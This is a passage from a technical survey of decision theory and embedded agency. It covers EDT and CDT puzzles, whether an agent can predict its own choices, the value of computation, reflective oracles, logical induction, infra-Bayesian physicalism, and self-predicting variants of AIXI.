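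Ellery Eells argued in several works, including *Metatickles and the dynamics of deliberation* (1984), that an agent can get the same result by introspection. Suppose the parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats leads people to pet kittens only by making them want to, and that 60% of people with a strong urge are infected, whether or not they give in to it. An agent that notices a strong urge in itself should already be 60% confident that it is infected. Petting the kitten provides no further evidence of infection, so EDT allows it.

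This works only if the agent can tell what it wants and the parasite has no other route to its behaviour. If the parasite also acted directly on the hand muscles, petting would still be evidence of infection. Skyrms doubts that introspection will always remove the correlation between act and state, but his main objection is that even if it would, an EDT agent still has to decide whether to introspect. In Newcomb's problem, it may refuse to examine its leanings for the same reason that it refuses to look inside the opaque box. Requiring it to update and recalculate therefore conflicts with maximizing expected utility, the principle that EDT was supposed to supply. A CDT agent has no such motive to avoid introspection and will want to use what it learns about itself, setting aside the effort of thinking and the risk of getting stuck.

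Some decisions have no ratifiable act, and critics have used them against CDT. Joyce analyzes one that Andy Egan published in 2007. An agent has a gun aimed at a tyrant. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −10, and refraining is worth 0. Thirty percent of people have a brain lesion that gives them the nerve to shoot but would make them miss. In this situation, 70% of people with the lesion shoot, and 10% of people without it do.

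At first, shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. But 75% of those who shoot have the lesion, so once the agent has decided to shoot, shooting is worth −5. If it decides to refrain, its probability of having the lesion falls to 12.5%, and shooting is worth 7.5. Egan concludes that CDT wrongly recommends shooting. Joyce replies that under CDT, an agent should evaluate acts by its current beliefs, but should not act on those evaluations until it has used all its evidence about what the acts will cause, including which act it is inclined to choose. An agent that does this ends up 50% sure that it has the lesion. Both acts are then worth 0, and it may do either. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (2012), Joyce accepts that such an agent can rationally choose something it knows it will regret.

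Joyce is less sure what the agent should believe about itself while it deliberates. It could treat its leaning as a new fact about itself and keep fixed how strongly shooting indicates the lesion, in which case it ends up 60% likely to shoot. Or it could reason that it is typical, and that people with and without the lesion will shoot at the usual rates however strongly it feels inclined to, in which case it ends up 40% likely to shoot. Joyce favours the second approach but says he has no principled argument against the first.

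### Whether an agent can predict the choice it is making

All these calculations assign probabilities to the acts the agent is choosing between. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that the agent should have no such probabilities. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) takes the claim to cover only the options the agent is now deliberating about, so an agent may still estimate how likely it is to go to the gym next month, and other people may estimate what it will do now.

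The best-known arguments concern betting. Philosophers often identify an agent's probability for an event with the price it considers fair for a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz reconstructs Spohn's argument that this breaks down for one's own acts. Suppose an agent prefers B to A by 4. If it is offered a bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15, it buys the bet and does A, because the net gain of 5 exceeds the 4 it loses by not doing B. If the bet costs 4 and pays 6, the net gain is only 2, so it declines. Both bets would be fair if A had a probability of 2/3. The agent's response depends on whether the gain is big enough to change its choice, so it doesn't measure how likely the agent thought A was.

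Levi's version has a more drastic conclusion. An agent that prefers A would pay up to the whole prize for a bet on A, because it can make sure of winning. If its probability for A is the price it would pay, it must be certain that it will do A. Levi also holds that an act is not a real option for an agent that is certain not to do it. Only rational acts would then be options, and a theory of rational choice could never rule out an act that the agent might otherwise have done. To avoid this, Levi denies that the agent should have probabilities for the acts it is choosing between.

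Rabinowicz objects that the agent's willingness to buy the bet together with doing A doesn't show that it would buy the bet by itself. Similarly, a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if there is any doubt about whether they will swerve. Levi answers that there is no room for such doubt here, because the agent controls both the bet and the act. If it didn't control the act, it wouldn't be deliberating about it.

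That answer saves Levi's calculation but not the step from prices to probabilities. Offering an agent a bet on its own act changes its reasons for acting, and so changes the probability that the bet was supposed to measure. This makes the bet a bad measure, but it doesn't show that the agent had no probability for the act. Rabinowicz describes a bet that would avoid the problem in principle. The agent commits itself to a bet on A without knowing whether it will have to buy the bet or sell it, so the commitment gives it no motive to do A or to avoid it. If the agent is cautious enough to judge the deal by its worse side, it will accept only a price that matches its probability. Levi himself claims only that probabilities for one's options are useless in deliberation if the agent can't use them to calculate expected utility, not that they are incoherent.

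Spohn also argues that an agent's probabilities for its own acts are useless, because it should choose the best act however likely it is to do so. Rabinowicz replies that these probabilities can help an agent decide which options to consider seriously, and that they explain why deliberation is unstable in cases like Death in Damascus. The mean demon case shows this most clearly. The agent needs a probability for the demon's forecast, and because of how forecasts and acts are related, that probability fixes one for the agent's own act. Levi accepts this implication and concludes that such cases, including Newcomb's problem, are not proper decision problems. His position is consistent, but it leaves an agent without advice whenever others have acted on predictions of what it will do.

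Joyce goes further than Rabinowicz. In *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions* (2002), he argues that beliefs about one's own acts are essential to understanding human agency. A belief that one will decide on A can be self-fulfilling, so an agent need not match that belief to its past record. Becoming more confident that one will do A supplies evidence that one will. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), Joyce uses this idea against Jeffrey's doubts about Newcomb's problem. He argues that a deliberating agent can create evidence about its act that outweighs any earlier correlation between acts and states.

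Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think much of this dispute is about words. Both sides agree that something in the agent grows stronger as the agent makes up its mind, and that this state doesn't depend on evidence in the ordinary way. Joyce counts it as a kind of belief, while the tradition that goes back to Ramsey calls it an intention. Liu and Price also imagine an agent whose phone assistant calculates probabilities for everything the agent might do. Whether the agent has probabilities for its current options depends on whether the assistant counts as part of the agent. The same question arises for a program with a separate module that forecasts its outputs.

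Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, objects that if deliberating agents have no probabilities for their options, their beliefs have gaps every time they deliberate, which threatens the standard accounts of conditional probability and updating. In one of his examples, a diner gives probability one half to ordering red wine at seven. If she has no such probability at seven because she is deliberating, she can't follow the rule that her present probability should equal the expected value of her later one. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that every agent that takes time to think has such gaps. In their example, Miss Marple was 75% sure before lunch that the butler did it, found new evidence over lunch and is now thinking it over. Her old figure is out of date and she doesn't have a new one yet.

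In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova considers someone who has kept 30% of her exercise resolutions and is deciding whether to train for a marathon. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on her running as on someone with a 30% chance of winning a place by lottery. Vavova argues that the runner should not treat the two cases alike, because keeping up the training is up to her and winning a lottery is not. The record is still useful for planning. For example, a smoker who knows how often people fail to quit can arrange support and avoid quitting during a stressful month. On this view, an agent may use its record to choose a method, but should not treat the record as settling what it will do.

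### What another computation is worth

Most thinking is about something other than which way one is leaning. Good used the term "dynamic probability" for probabilities that change through thought alone, and thought that satisfies condition M is worth having if it is free. But it usually takes time. In 1968, Good suggested choosing which chess moves to analyze by how much the analysis was expected to improve the choice of move. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace how Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea into a general method around 1990. The value of a computation c is

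E(value of the act chosen after c) − value of the best act now − cost of thinking

The first term assumes that the agent will do whatever further thinking is worthwhile, and the last term includes the expected cost of that thinking. When no computation has positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

Suppose the robot has stored recordings of its elbow and its shoulder but hasn't analyzed them. Each joint is equally likely to be sound or faulty, independently of the other. Lifting the crate is worth 10 if both joints are sound and −10 otherwise, and calling for help is worth 3. Each analysis is always right and uses up time worth 0.5.

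Without analysis, lifting is worth 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10 = −5, so the robot calls for help and gets 3. If it analyzes both recordings, it will lift with probability 1/4 and call for help otherwise, which is worth 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 3 = 4.75. Each analysis subtracts 0.5, and the robot needs the second only if the first joint is sound, so the analyses subtract 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 on average. Starting the analysis is therefore worth 4.75 − 3 − 0.75 = 1.

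A simpler method, which Hay and colleagues credit to Russell and Wefald, is to evaluate each computation as if it were the last. With this method, the robot would not run even the first analysis. Lifting is still worth only 0 if the analysis shows that the elbow is sound, so the robot will call for help whatever the result, and the analysis alone is worth −0.5. Hay and colleagues prove that this method never leads an agent to compute when the best policy would be to stop, but it often stops too early, because changing one's mind can take more than one computation.

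The value of a computation about one option also depends on the agent's other options. In an example from Hay and colleagues, one action is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, a second is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and a third has a known value. Finding out the true value of an uncertain action reduces the agent's utility by 0.2. The table shows how much the agent gains by investigating each action first, compared with choosing immediately.

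| Known value of the third action | Gain from examining the first action first | Gain from examining the second action first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| 1 | 0.1375 | 0.2 |

There is nothing to learn about the third action, but its value determines what to think about first. When it is worth 1, it is a good fallback if the second action turns out badly.

An agent that follows the best policy can still spend more time on a decision than the decision was worth. Hay and colleagues prove that the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation, but the number in a particular case can be far higher. Suppose the agent runs simulations to find out whether an act succeeds one-third or two-thirds of the time. After one success and one failure, its beliefs are back where they started, so another simulation is worth exactly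 as much as the first was. If the first was worth running, the agent should therefore run another, despite the time it has already spent.

### The cost of deciding what to think about

The robot had to calculate that analyzing the recordings was worth 1, and that calculation also takes time. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) notes that the exact value of a computation is generally too hard to calculate, so programs have to approximate it. Deciding how much effort to put into the approximation also takes effort, as does deciding how much effort to put into that decision, and so on without end. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) concludes that choosing computations perfectly will often be worse than not choosing them at all, because a good reasoner without this extra layer would have reached the same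 answer with less effort. Putting some effort into choosing them can still be better than either extreme.

The robot's figures show how this can happen. If each analysis always reduces the payoff by 0.5, a robot that always starts the analysis gains 1. A robot that first deliberates about whether to start, reducing its payoff by 0.3, reaches the same decision and gains only 0.7. Now suppose that half the time the processor is busy and each analysis reduces the payoff by 2. Starting when the processor is busy loses 1.25, so always starting loses 0.125 on average. If the robot instead checks whether the processor is busy, again reducing its payoff by 0.3, and starts only if it is free, it gains 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.2 on average. With a more thorough check that reduced the payoff by 0.6, it would lose 0.1 on average and would do better to call for help without deliberating.

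To know that the less demanding check is the right one, the robot would have to do this arithmetic too. *Learning to select computations* (2017) treats thinking as a series of choices in which each computation is an action that uses resources. This makes the problem precise, but solving it also takes computation. A designer can do that work in advance by looking for the program that performs best on a given machine, counting all its thinking time against it, a standard known as bounded optimality. The robot then runs the check out of habit. It could examine that habit, but only by relying on another it has not examined.

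## Ways to hold consistent beliefs about one's own behaviour

No forecaster can correctly tell the program D whether it will lift or call for help, because D reads the forecast and does the opposite. A forecaster can still give D a correct probability of lifting if the forecaster sometimes answers at random.

### An oracle that may toss a coin

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano developed this idea in 2015. An oracle, in computer science, is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer by itself. Their reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can toss coins and can also consult the same oracle. Each question names a program, a history (the program's input) and a threshold p between 0 and 1. The oracle then answers by these rules:

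- if the program's chance of outputting 1 on that history is above p, it answers "above";
- if the chance is below p, it answers "below";
- if the chance is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any probability of "above".

Let output 1 stand for lifting. D obtains its own source code by quining and asks the oracle whether its chance of lifting is above 1/2. D calls for help if the answer is "above" and lifts if it is "below". Let r be the probability that the oracle answers "above", so that D lifts with probability 1 − r.

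If r were 1, D would never lift, and the oracle should have answered "below". If r were 0, D would always lift, and the oracle should have answered "above". So r lies strictly between 0 and 1, which means the oracle's answer is random. The rules allow a random answer only when D's chance of lifting, 1 − r, is exactly 1/2, so r = 1/2. D lifts half the time, and the oracle is right about that probability, although nobody can predict what D will do on a particular occasion.

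The bias of the oracle's coin depends on the program. A more cautious version of D queries the oracle twice with the same question and calls for help only if both answers are "above". It lifts with probability 1 − r², which again has to equal 1/2, so r is about 0.71. A version that queries once with a threshold of 0.8 lifts 80% of the time, so the oracle answers "above" 20% of the time.

A program can use the oracle to estimate its probability of taking any act. It first queries whether the probability is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the answer. Each query halves the remaining range, so ten queries narrow it to less than a thousandth. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that this search uses only the program's description and never runs the program. It therefore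 avoids the endless loop of a program that tries to simulate itself. However, the search never establishes that the probability is exactly 1/2, and this remaining imprecision prevents D from causing a contradiction.

Some programs don't always finish. Suppose one outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle treats it as if it always finished, dividing the missing 0.2 between the two outputs in some fixed way. For example, it might answer as if the probability of a 1 were 0.4.

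### Why such an oracle exists

A table can list, for every possible question, the probability that the oracle answers "above". The table determines how likely each program is to output 1, and those probabilities determine which answers the rules require. The table describes a reflective oracle if it meets the requirements it generates, which makes it a fixed point, like the consistent probabilities in transparent Newcomb.

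Brouwer's theorem guaranteed a fixed point in that case, but it applies only to continuous functions. Here the required value of r jumps from 0 to 1 as D's chance of lifting passes 1/2. Allowing randomization fills the gap, because the rules then accept every r from 0 to 1 when that chance is exactly 1/2. Shizuo Kakutani extended Brouwer's theorem to rules that accept a range of values at some points, and a version of his theorem for infinitely many questions guarantees that a suitable table exists. Wyeth and colleagues note that the original proof was non-constructive, so it didn't show how to calculate the table.

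John Nash used Kakutani's theorem in 1950 to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies, which are rules for choosing at random. Rock-paper-scissors shows how this relates to the oracle. Suppose two programs play it, and each asks the oracle about the other and then makes the best reply. If one were more likely to play rock than anything else, the other would never play scissors, and the first would then do better with paper than with rock. The probabilities are consistent only if each program plays every move one third of the time. All three moves are then equally good, so choosing the best reply doesn't determine how often to play each one. The oracle's random answers at these ties produce the equal mixture.

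Some programs are consistent with more than one forecast. For example, a program might query a reflective oracle about whether its chance of lifting is above 1/2, then lift if the answer is "above" and call for help otherwise. Chances of 0, 1/2 and 1 all satisfy the rules. Different reflective oracles therefore disagree about this program, and each is right about what the program does when it consults that oracle. The oracle's answer determines the program's action, just as the forecast determines the action of the agent that would do whatever a forecaster announced.

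### A grain of truth

The one-third solution to rock-paper-scissors assumes that the players already have correct beliefs about each other. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players can learn such beliefs. Their players repeat a game forever, each maximizing expected utility and updating a prior over the others' strategies. If every prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, the players learn to predict each other, and their play approaches an equilibrium.

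The condition is hard to meet. Suppose each player's prior covers every computable strategy. The best reply to such a prior is usually not computable, so a player who uses it is following a strategy that the other player's prior leaves out. Two copies of AIXI would be in this position. The players need a set of strategies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about that set.

A small set of this kind exists for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy in it cooperates until a chosen round, or until anyone defects, and then defects forever. After a defection, every strategy in the set defects, so the best reply is to defect too. Before that, a player who expects the opponent to defect first in round 10 should defect from round 9, which is also a strategy in the set. However, this set is tailored to one game. The set of all possible strategies contains every best reply, but it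 is too large for any prior to give each member positive probability.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proposed the first solution with a rich set of strategies in 2016. The set contains every strategy that a program can carry out using one fixed reflective oracle. We can list all such programs, so a prior can give each some weight. The oracle turns programs that might run forever into proper strategies.

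It remains to show that the best replies are in the set. A program with the oracle can estimate the value of each act as accurately as it likes, but if two acts are equally good, no finite amount of precision will reveal the tie. Wyeth and colleagues get around this with one more question. If the acts have values V(a) and V(b) between 0 and 1, the agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

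(V(a) − V(b) + 1) / 2

and asks the oracle whether that probability is above 1/2. If a is worth 0.7 and b is worth 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers "above" and the agent does a. If the acts are tied, the oracle may answer at random, but then either act is a best reply.

Wyeth and colleagues say the 2016 paper did not correctly state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem, because it concentrated on games whose rules the players don't know. They supply that proof, showing that in any computable repeated game with known payoffs, players whose priors cover the whole set come to play almost as they would in an approximate equilibrium.

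This is surprising in a game like matching pennies, where two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match and the other if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random, yet a player who maximizes expected utility never needs to randomize. In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young used this to argue that such learning usually fails. If we change the payoffs by tiny random amounts, the two sides of the coin almost never have exactly equal value, so rational players don't randomize, and a predictable player can be beaten. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set is countable, so it can't include arbitrary real-valued changes. The oracle also decides how to complete programs that might not finish, which gives it enough influence over the players' beliefs to make the two values exactly equal.

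When the players don't know the rules, maximizing expected utility may not be enough, because a player may wrongly believe that exploring is too dangerous. Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling instead. From time to time, each player draws a possible environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the real one. In any computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is close to a best reply then approaches 1, even if the players don't know at first that anyone else exists.

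Both results require all players to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for separate people. The requirement is easier to accept for an agent that uses one oracle to model both itself and its surroundings.

### How far the oracle is out of reach

No program can answer every question that a reflective oracle answers, but the oracle can be limit computable. A quantity is limit computable if some program produces a series of guesses that converges to it, even though we may never know how close the latest guess is. For example, we can guess whether a program will ever halt by running it and answering "no" until it halts and "yes" afterwards. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right, but while it is still "no", we can't tell whether it is final.

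Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, and that the strategies that approach equilibrium can be too. A real machine could therefore approximate them, but it could not determine when the approximation was good enough to act on. The agents in these theorems also weigh infinitely many programs and plan over an unlimited future. They are embedded in the sense that they can reason about agents like themselves, but they have unlimited computation, unlike any physical agent.

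### A predictor that belongs to its own hypotheses

The same tool changes a standard model of learning. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that considers every program that might be generating a sequence of bits, gives shorter programs more weight and updates on each new bit. AIXI uses this method to learn about its environment. The predictor's forecasts are only limit computable, so none of the computable hypotheses it considers can use them. An ordinary oracle, which never randomizes, doesn't help, because it enlarges the set of hypotheses but the best predictor for the larger set needs more computing power than those hypotheses have.

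With a reflective oracle, the predictor can be one of its own hypotheses. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, uses this to show that the predictor learns rules that cover only part of its input. For example, every even-numbered bit might repeat the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. Earlier work had shown that the ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn this rule, although a normalized version succeeds.

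Kusum's proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule on even bits and copies the predictor's forecasts on odd bits. This hypothesis is in the predictor's set because programs with the oracle can compute those forecasts. For every hypothesis in the set, the predictor gives any sequence at least 2⁻ᵏ times the probability that the hypothesis gives it, where k is roughly the hypothesis's description length in bits. Here the predictor and the hypothesis give the odd bits the same probabilities, so those cancel. The hypothesis gives every correct even bit a probability of 1, so the product of the predictor's probabilities for those bits is at least 2⁻ᵏ. If k is 20, the predictor can give the correct even bit a probability of one half or less at most 20 times, however long the sequence is.

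A similar comparison shows that the predictor is well calibrated on every sequence. If it infinitely often gives a bit a probability between 30% and 40% of being 1, the share of those bits that are 1 gets arbitrarily close to that range, as long as forecasts near the ends of the range count for less.

Kusum also constructs a predictor whose forecasts allow a program to compute every hypothesis in the set. The construction encodes the hypotheses' probabilities in the forecasts for histories made up of a run of 1s followed by a single 0. Any actual sequence passes through at most one such history, so the encoding changes at most one forecast along that sequence. An agent with this predictor could recover every hypothesis it considers possible by examining its forecasts, including those for histories that never occur. Kusum leaves open whether the usual predictor has this property.

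### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues describe logical induction, an algorithm that an ordinary computer could run without an oracle, given enough time. Each day it sets prices for shares in mathematical statements. A share pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 70 cents stands for a probability of 70%. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements.

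The algorithm is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit its prices. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can compute its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the prices if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks only what it spends before the theorem prover proves the statement, and afterwards it gains 50 cents a day, so the algorithm setting this price is not a logical inductor.

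Traders can improve the prices without knowing which statements are true. If a statement costs 40 cents and its negation costs 50 cents, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and be sure of getting $1. A market that offered such deals forever would be exploitable, so in a logical inductor the sum of the two prices must approach $1 over time.

The algorithm combines all the efficient traders into one fund, with a limited budget for each, and looks for prices at which the fund has almost nothing to gain. Such prices can be found by raising the price of every statement the fund would buy and lowering the price of every statement it would sell, while keeping all prices between $0 and $1. If the traders respond continuously to prices, Brouwer's theorem guarantees a set of prices that this adjustment leaves unchanged. At those prices the fund buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't make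 a profit. The algorithm searches for prices close enough to these that the fund can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, or at most $1 in total.

### What a logical inductor believes about itself

Some of the statements traded in the market are about the market's own prices. Take a series of statements, one for each day, that the price of some other statement is between 60 and 70 cents that day. The inductor learns to price these statements near $1 on days when the other statement's price is well inside that range, and near zero on days when it is well outside. The margin required shrinks towards zero over time, so the inductor comes to know its own current beliefs, except when a price is at the very edge of the range.

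Traders can bet on the statement "the price of this statement today is below 80 cents." If the price is below 80 cents, the statement is true and they should buy. If the price is 80 cents or more, the statement is false and they should sell. For a series of such statements, one for each day, the price converges to 80 cents, ending up so close that no efficient trader can profit by guessing whether it will be above or below.

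Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a very precise brain scanner, who asks how likely you think it is that at 10 a.m. tomorrow you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. A probability of 80% or more makes the claim false, and a lower one makes it true, which pushes your probability towards 80%. The oracle's answer to the version of D with a threshold of 0.8 is similar, but the oracle avoids a contradiction by randomising, whereas the inductor's prices are definite but too close to the threshold for the traders to predict which side they will fall on.

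Over time, a logical inductor's estimate of a quantity also approaches its estimate of what it will think the quantity is on a later day. Once the two are close, it doesn't regard a quantity as small while expecting to find out tomorrow that it is large. Condition M has the same consequence for an agent's present and later probabilities, but a logical inductor can do all of its learning by thinking.

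The self-trust theorem is closer to total trust. In rough terms, for a statement A and a probability p,

P(A | my later probability for A is above p) ≥ p

with an error that shrinks to zero. If the inductor supposes that it will later be more than 95% sure of A, it is already at least about 95% sure of A on that supposition, even if it now thinks A is unlikely.

The theorem has to use a gradual cutoff at p instead of a sharp one. Let A be "my later probability for A will be below one half." Given that the later probability is exactly one half, A is false, so the inductor should assign A a probability near zero, whereas Condition M would require one half. Given only that the later probability is very close to one half, the inductor assigns A about one half, because it can't predict whether the later probability will fall below one half. So the inductor trusts its later beliefs in general,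 but can still correct them where a statement about those beliefs would make them wrong.

The inductor learns to trust formal proof in a similar way. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor is nearly certain by day n that Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction shorter than f(n) symbols. It never becomes certain that there is no proof of a contradiction of any length. This trust is weaker than the blanket trust that the Löbian obstacle rules out, and the inductor gains it from experience, without a proof.

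### What holds only in the long run

These theorems describe what happens as the number of days goes to infinity. They mostly concern series of statements that a program can generate quickly, so they guarantee little about any one statement on any one day. We could replace the prices for the first million days with nonsense, and the result would still be a logical inductor.

No computable rule can determine how long to wait for good prices. Suppose one gave a deadline for the price of every provable statement to come within a given distance of $1. We could then test any statement by searching for a proof while watching its price. If the statement were provable, the search would find a proof. If it weren't, its price would stay some distance below $1 in the long run and miss a deadline. This procedure would decide which statements are provable, which no program can do.

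The logical induction algorithm is also far too slow to use, and it can't direct its computation towards the statements that matter for a decision. The five-and-ten problem calls for reasoning from false mathematical assumptions, which Garrabrant and colleagues list as a further open problem. A logical inductor may reason sensibly from an assumption while it is still uncertain whether the assumption is false, but no theorem guarantees this.

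### Finding oneself among the world's computations

An agent could have good beliefs about what its program outputs and still not know where in the physical world that program is running. Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) is mainly about where the program is running. A hypothesis in this theory covers both what programs output and what state the physical world is in. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform is then applied to the hypothesis to derive which computations the world runs. Roughly, the world runs a computation if a different result from that computation would have required the world to be different.

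The agent knows its own source code and looks for it among the computations that a hypothesis implies the world runs. If the hypothesis implies that the world runs this code on a certain input, then under that hypothesis the agent, or a copy of it, receives that input. The agent needs no boundary between itself and the world, because it locates itself by its code.

"Infra-Bayesian" in the theory's name refers to how it represents uncertainty. A hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. Kusum mentions that Kosoy used such sets earlier for models that describe only part of what an agent sees.

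The agent's goals also concern which computations run. In Kosoy's original version, the agent can't treat an additional computation as bad in itself, so it could not object to a simulation of someone in pain merely because it was running. This is a serious drawback for anyone hoping to give the agent human values.

### Comparing the three

| | Reflective oracles | Logical induction | Infra-Bayesian physicalism |
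|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can know about itself | Its code, and the probability of each of its acts to any precision | Its code and, in the long run, its current prices to within a shrinking error | Its code and, under each hypothesis, the inputs on which the world runs it |
| What it must leave uncertain | Its act, when a definite forecast would change the act | Which side of a line its price is on, when the answer would move the price | Which hypothesis is true, and what its code will output before it has decided |
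| Computation needed | More than any program has, though a program can approach it in the limit | A program can run it, but far too slowly to be useful | The theory defines an ideal agent and gives no practical algorithm |

The oracle's answers about D are correct from the first question, but no machine can contain an oracle. A logical inductor can run on a machine, but its beliefs about itself may remain badly wrong for an arbitrarily long time. An engineer could try to approximate either one, but would have no general way to tell when the approximation was good enough for the theorems to apply.

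## Agents that learn about themselves from their own actions

An agent that keeps a record of its past actions can learn to predict what it will do next, much as it learns to predict the weather. AIXI keeps such a record but never uses it to predict its own actions.

### How AIXI chooses

AIXI looks ahead a number of steps, m. At each step i it takes an action aᵢ and receives a percept eᵢ, which consists of an observation and a reward rᵢ. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write its rule in a form that comes to this at the first step: choose the a₁ that achieves

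maxₐ₁ Σₑ₁ maxₐ₂ Σₑ₂ … maxₐₘ Σₑₘ ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) × (r₁ + … + rₘ)

To evaluate a first action, AIXI averages over the percepts that might follow it. For each percept, it assumes it will then take the best second action, averages over the next percepts, and so on to step m. The probabilities come from ξ, AIXI's mixture of all the environments it considers. AIXI updates ξ as Solomonoff's predictor does.

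The double bar separates the percepts, which AIXI predicts, from the actions, which it supplies. ξ takes actions as inputs and gives probabilities only to percepts, so AIXI has no probabilities for its own actions. Its future actions appear only after "max", as choices it will make correctly. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, remarks that for AIXI, deliberation crowds out prediction, as Levi recommended for everyone.

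In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a model of "space-time embedded" intelligence. In its strongest version, the agent is a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. If nothing distinguishes the agent's bits from any others, little can be proved about what the agent will learn.

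Four more recent designs stay closer to AIXI, giving it beliefs about its own actions but keeping its unlimited computing power. Wyeth admits that assuming unlimited computing power risks producing a "theory of nothing", since any agent inside a computationally limited universe is limited too. He defends the approach by arguing that some problems of embeddedness, such as an environment that damages the agent's code, have little to do with how fast the agent can compute.

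### Joint AIXI

The most direct change to AIXI is to have it predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter define, applies Solomonoff's predictor to the whole sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂… of actions and percepts. It plans ahead as AIXI does, but uses this predictor's probability of each percept given everything that came before, including the latest action.

The agent's actions now count as evidence about which hypothesis is true, and this can mislead it. Suppose an agent's reward is always the same bit it outputs. One hypothesis, the copier, includes this rule but treats actions as coin tosses, so it gives each round a probability of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Another hypothesis, the guesser, gives each action a probability of 0.9 but each reward only 0.6, so it gives each round a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The guesser's weight grows relative to the copier's in every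 round, although it is worse at predicting rewards. AIXI would compare only the reward predictions, 1 against 0.6, and would soon favour the copier.

Usually some other hypothesis predicts actions as well as the guesser and rewards as well as the copier, and it beats both. But the hypotheses Solomonoff's predictor considers don't always include one like this. Wyeth and Hutter start from the known result that the ordinary Solomonoff predictor fails on sequences where every second bit repeats the one before. They show that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI fails in the same way. The probability joint AIXI gives to the full series of correct rewards falls to zero, whereas AIXI's stays above a fixed level.

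No program can generate this sequence of actions, so an adversary would have to supply it. Joint AIXI picks its own actions and may never pick these, which leaves open whether it fails in this environment. The analysis covers the worst case because joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so there was no guarantee that they would follow a pattern the predictor could learn.

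Normalizing the predictor helps with such sequences, and it also helps joint AIXI. Normalizing means taking the probability the predictor assigns to the sequence ending and dividing it among the possible next symbols. With a normalized predictor, joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever actions the adversary chooses. Wyeth and Hutter think the result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but they haven't ruled it out.

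They also mention a mixture that keeps the hypotheses about the whole record but weighs each one only by how well it predicted the percepts. That agent can learn the copying rule, because it gives any series of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI gives it. But its actions no longer shift weight between hypotheses.

### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) gives its agent, Self-AIXI, two separate sets of beliefs. Only percepts change its beliefs about the environment, and only its own actions change its beliefs about which policy it is following. Self-AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected value, assuming that it will afterwards behave as it predicts. It counts rewards far into the future but treats only its present action as a choice.

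This can still amount to planning far ahead. If Self-AIXI starts out predicting that it will act at random, it picks the action that is best if random actions follow. As its record grows, it learns to predict that it will choose this way, and starts to pick the action that is best if such choices follow. Each improvement becomes part of the behaviour it predicts, and the next improvement builds on it.

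MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, works on a similar principle. It searches ahead for a good move and trains a network to predict what the search will choose. Catt and colleagues wanted to explain why this works as well as it does. They also compared small approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three environments and equally well in two.

"Self-Predictive Universal AI" proves that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's under two conditions. One, called a grain of truth, is that Self-AIXI's beliefs give some weight to the policy it actually follows. The paper doesn't construct a set of policies that meets this condition, but Wyeth and colleagues later showed that the policies computable by programs with a reflective oracle include Self-AIXI's own.

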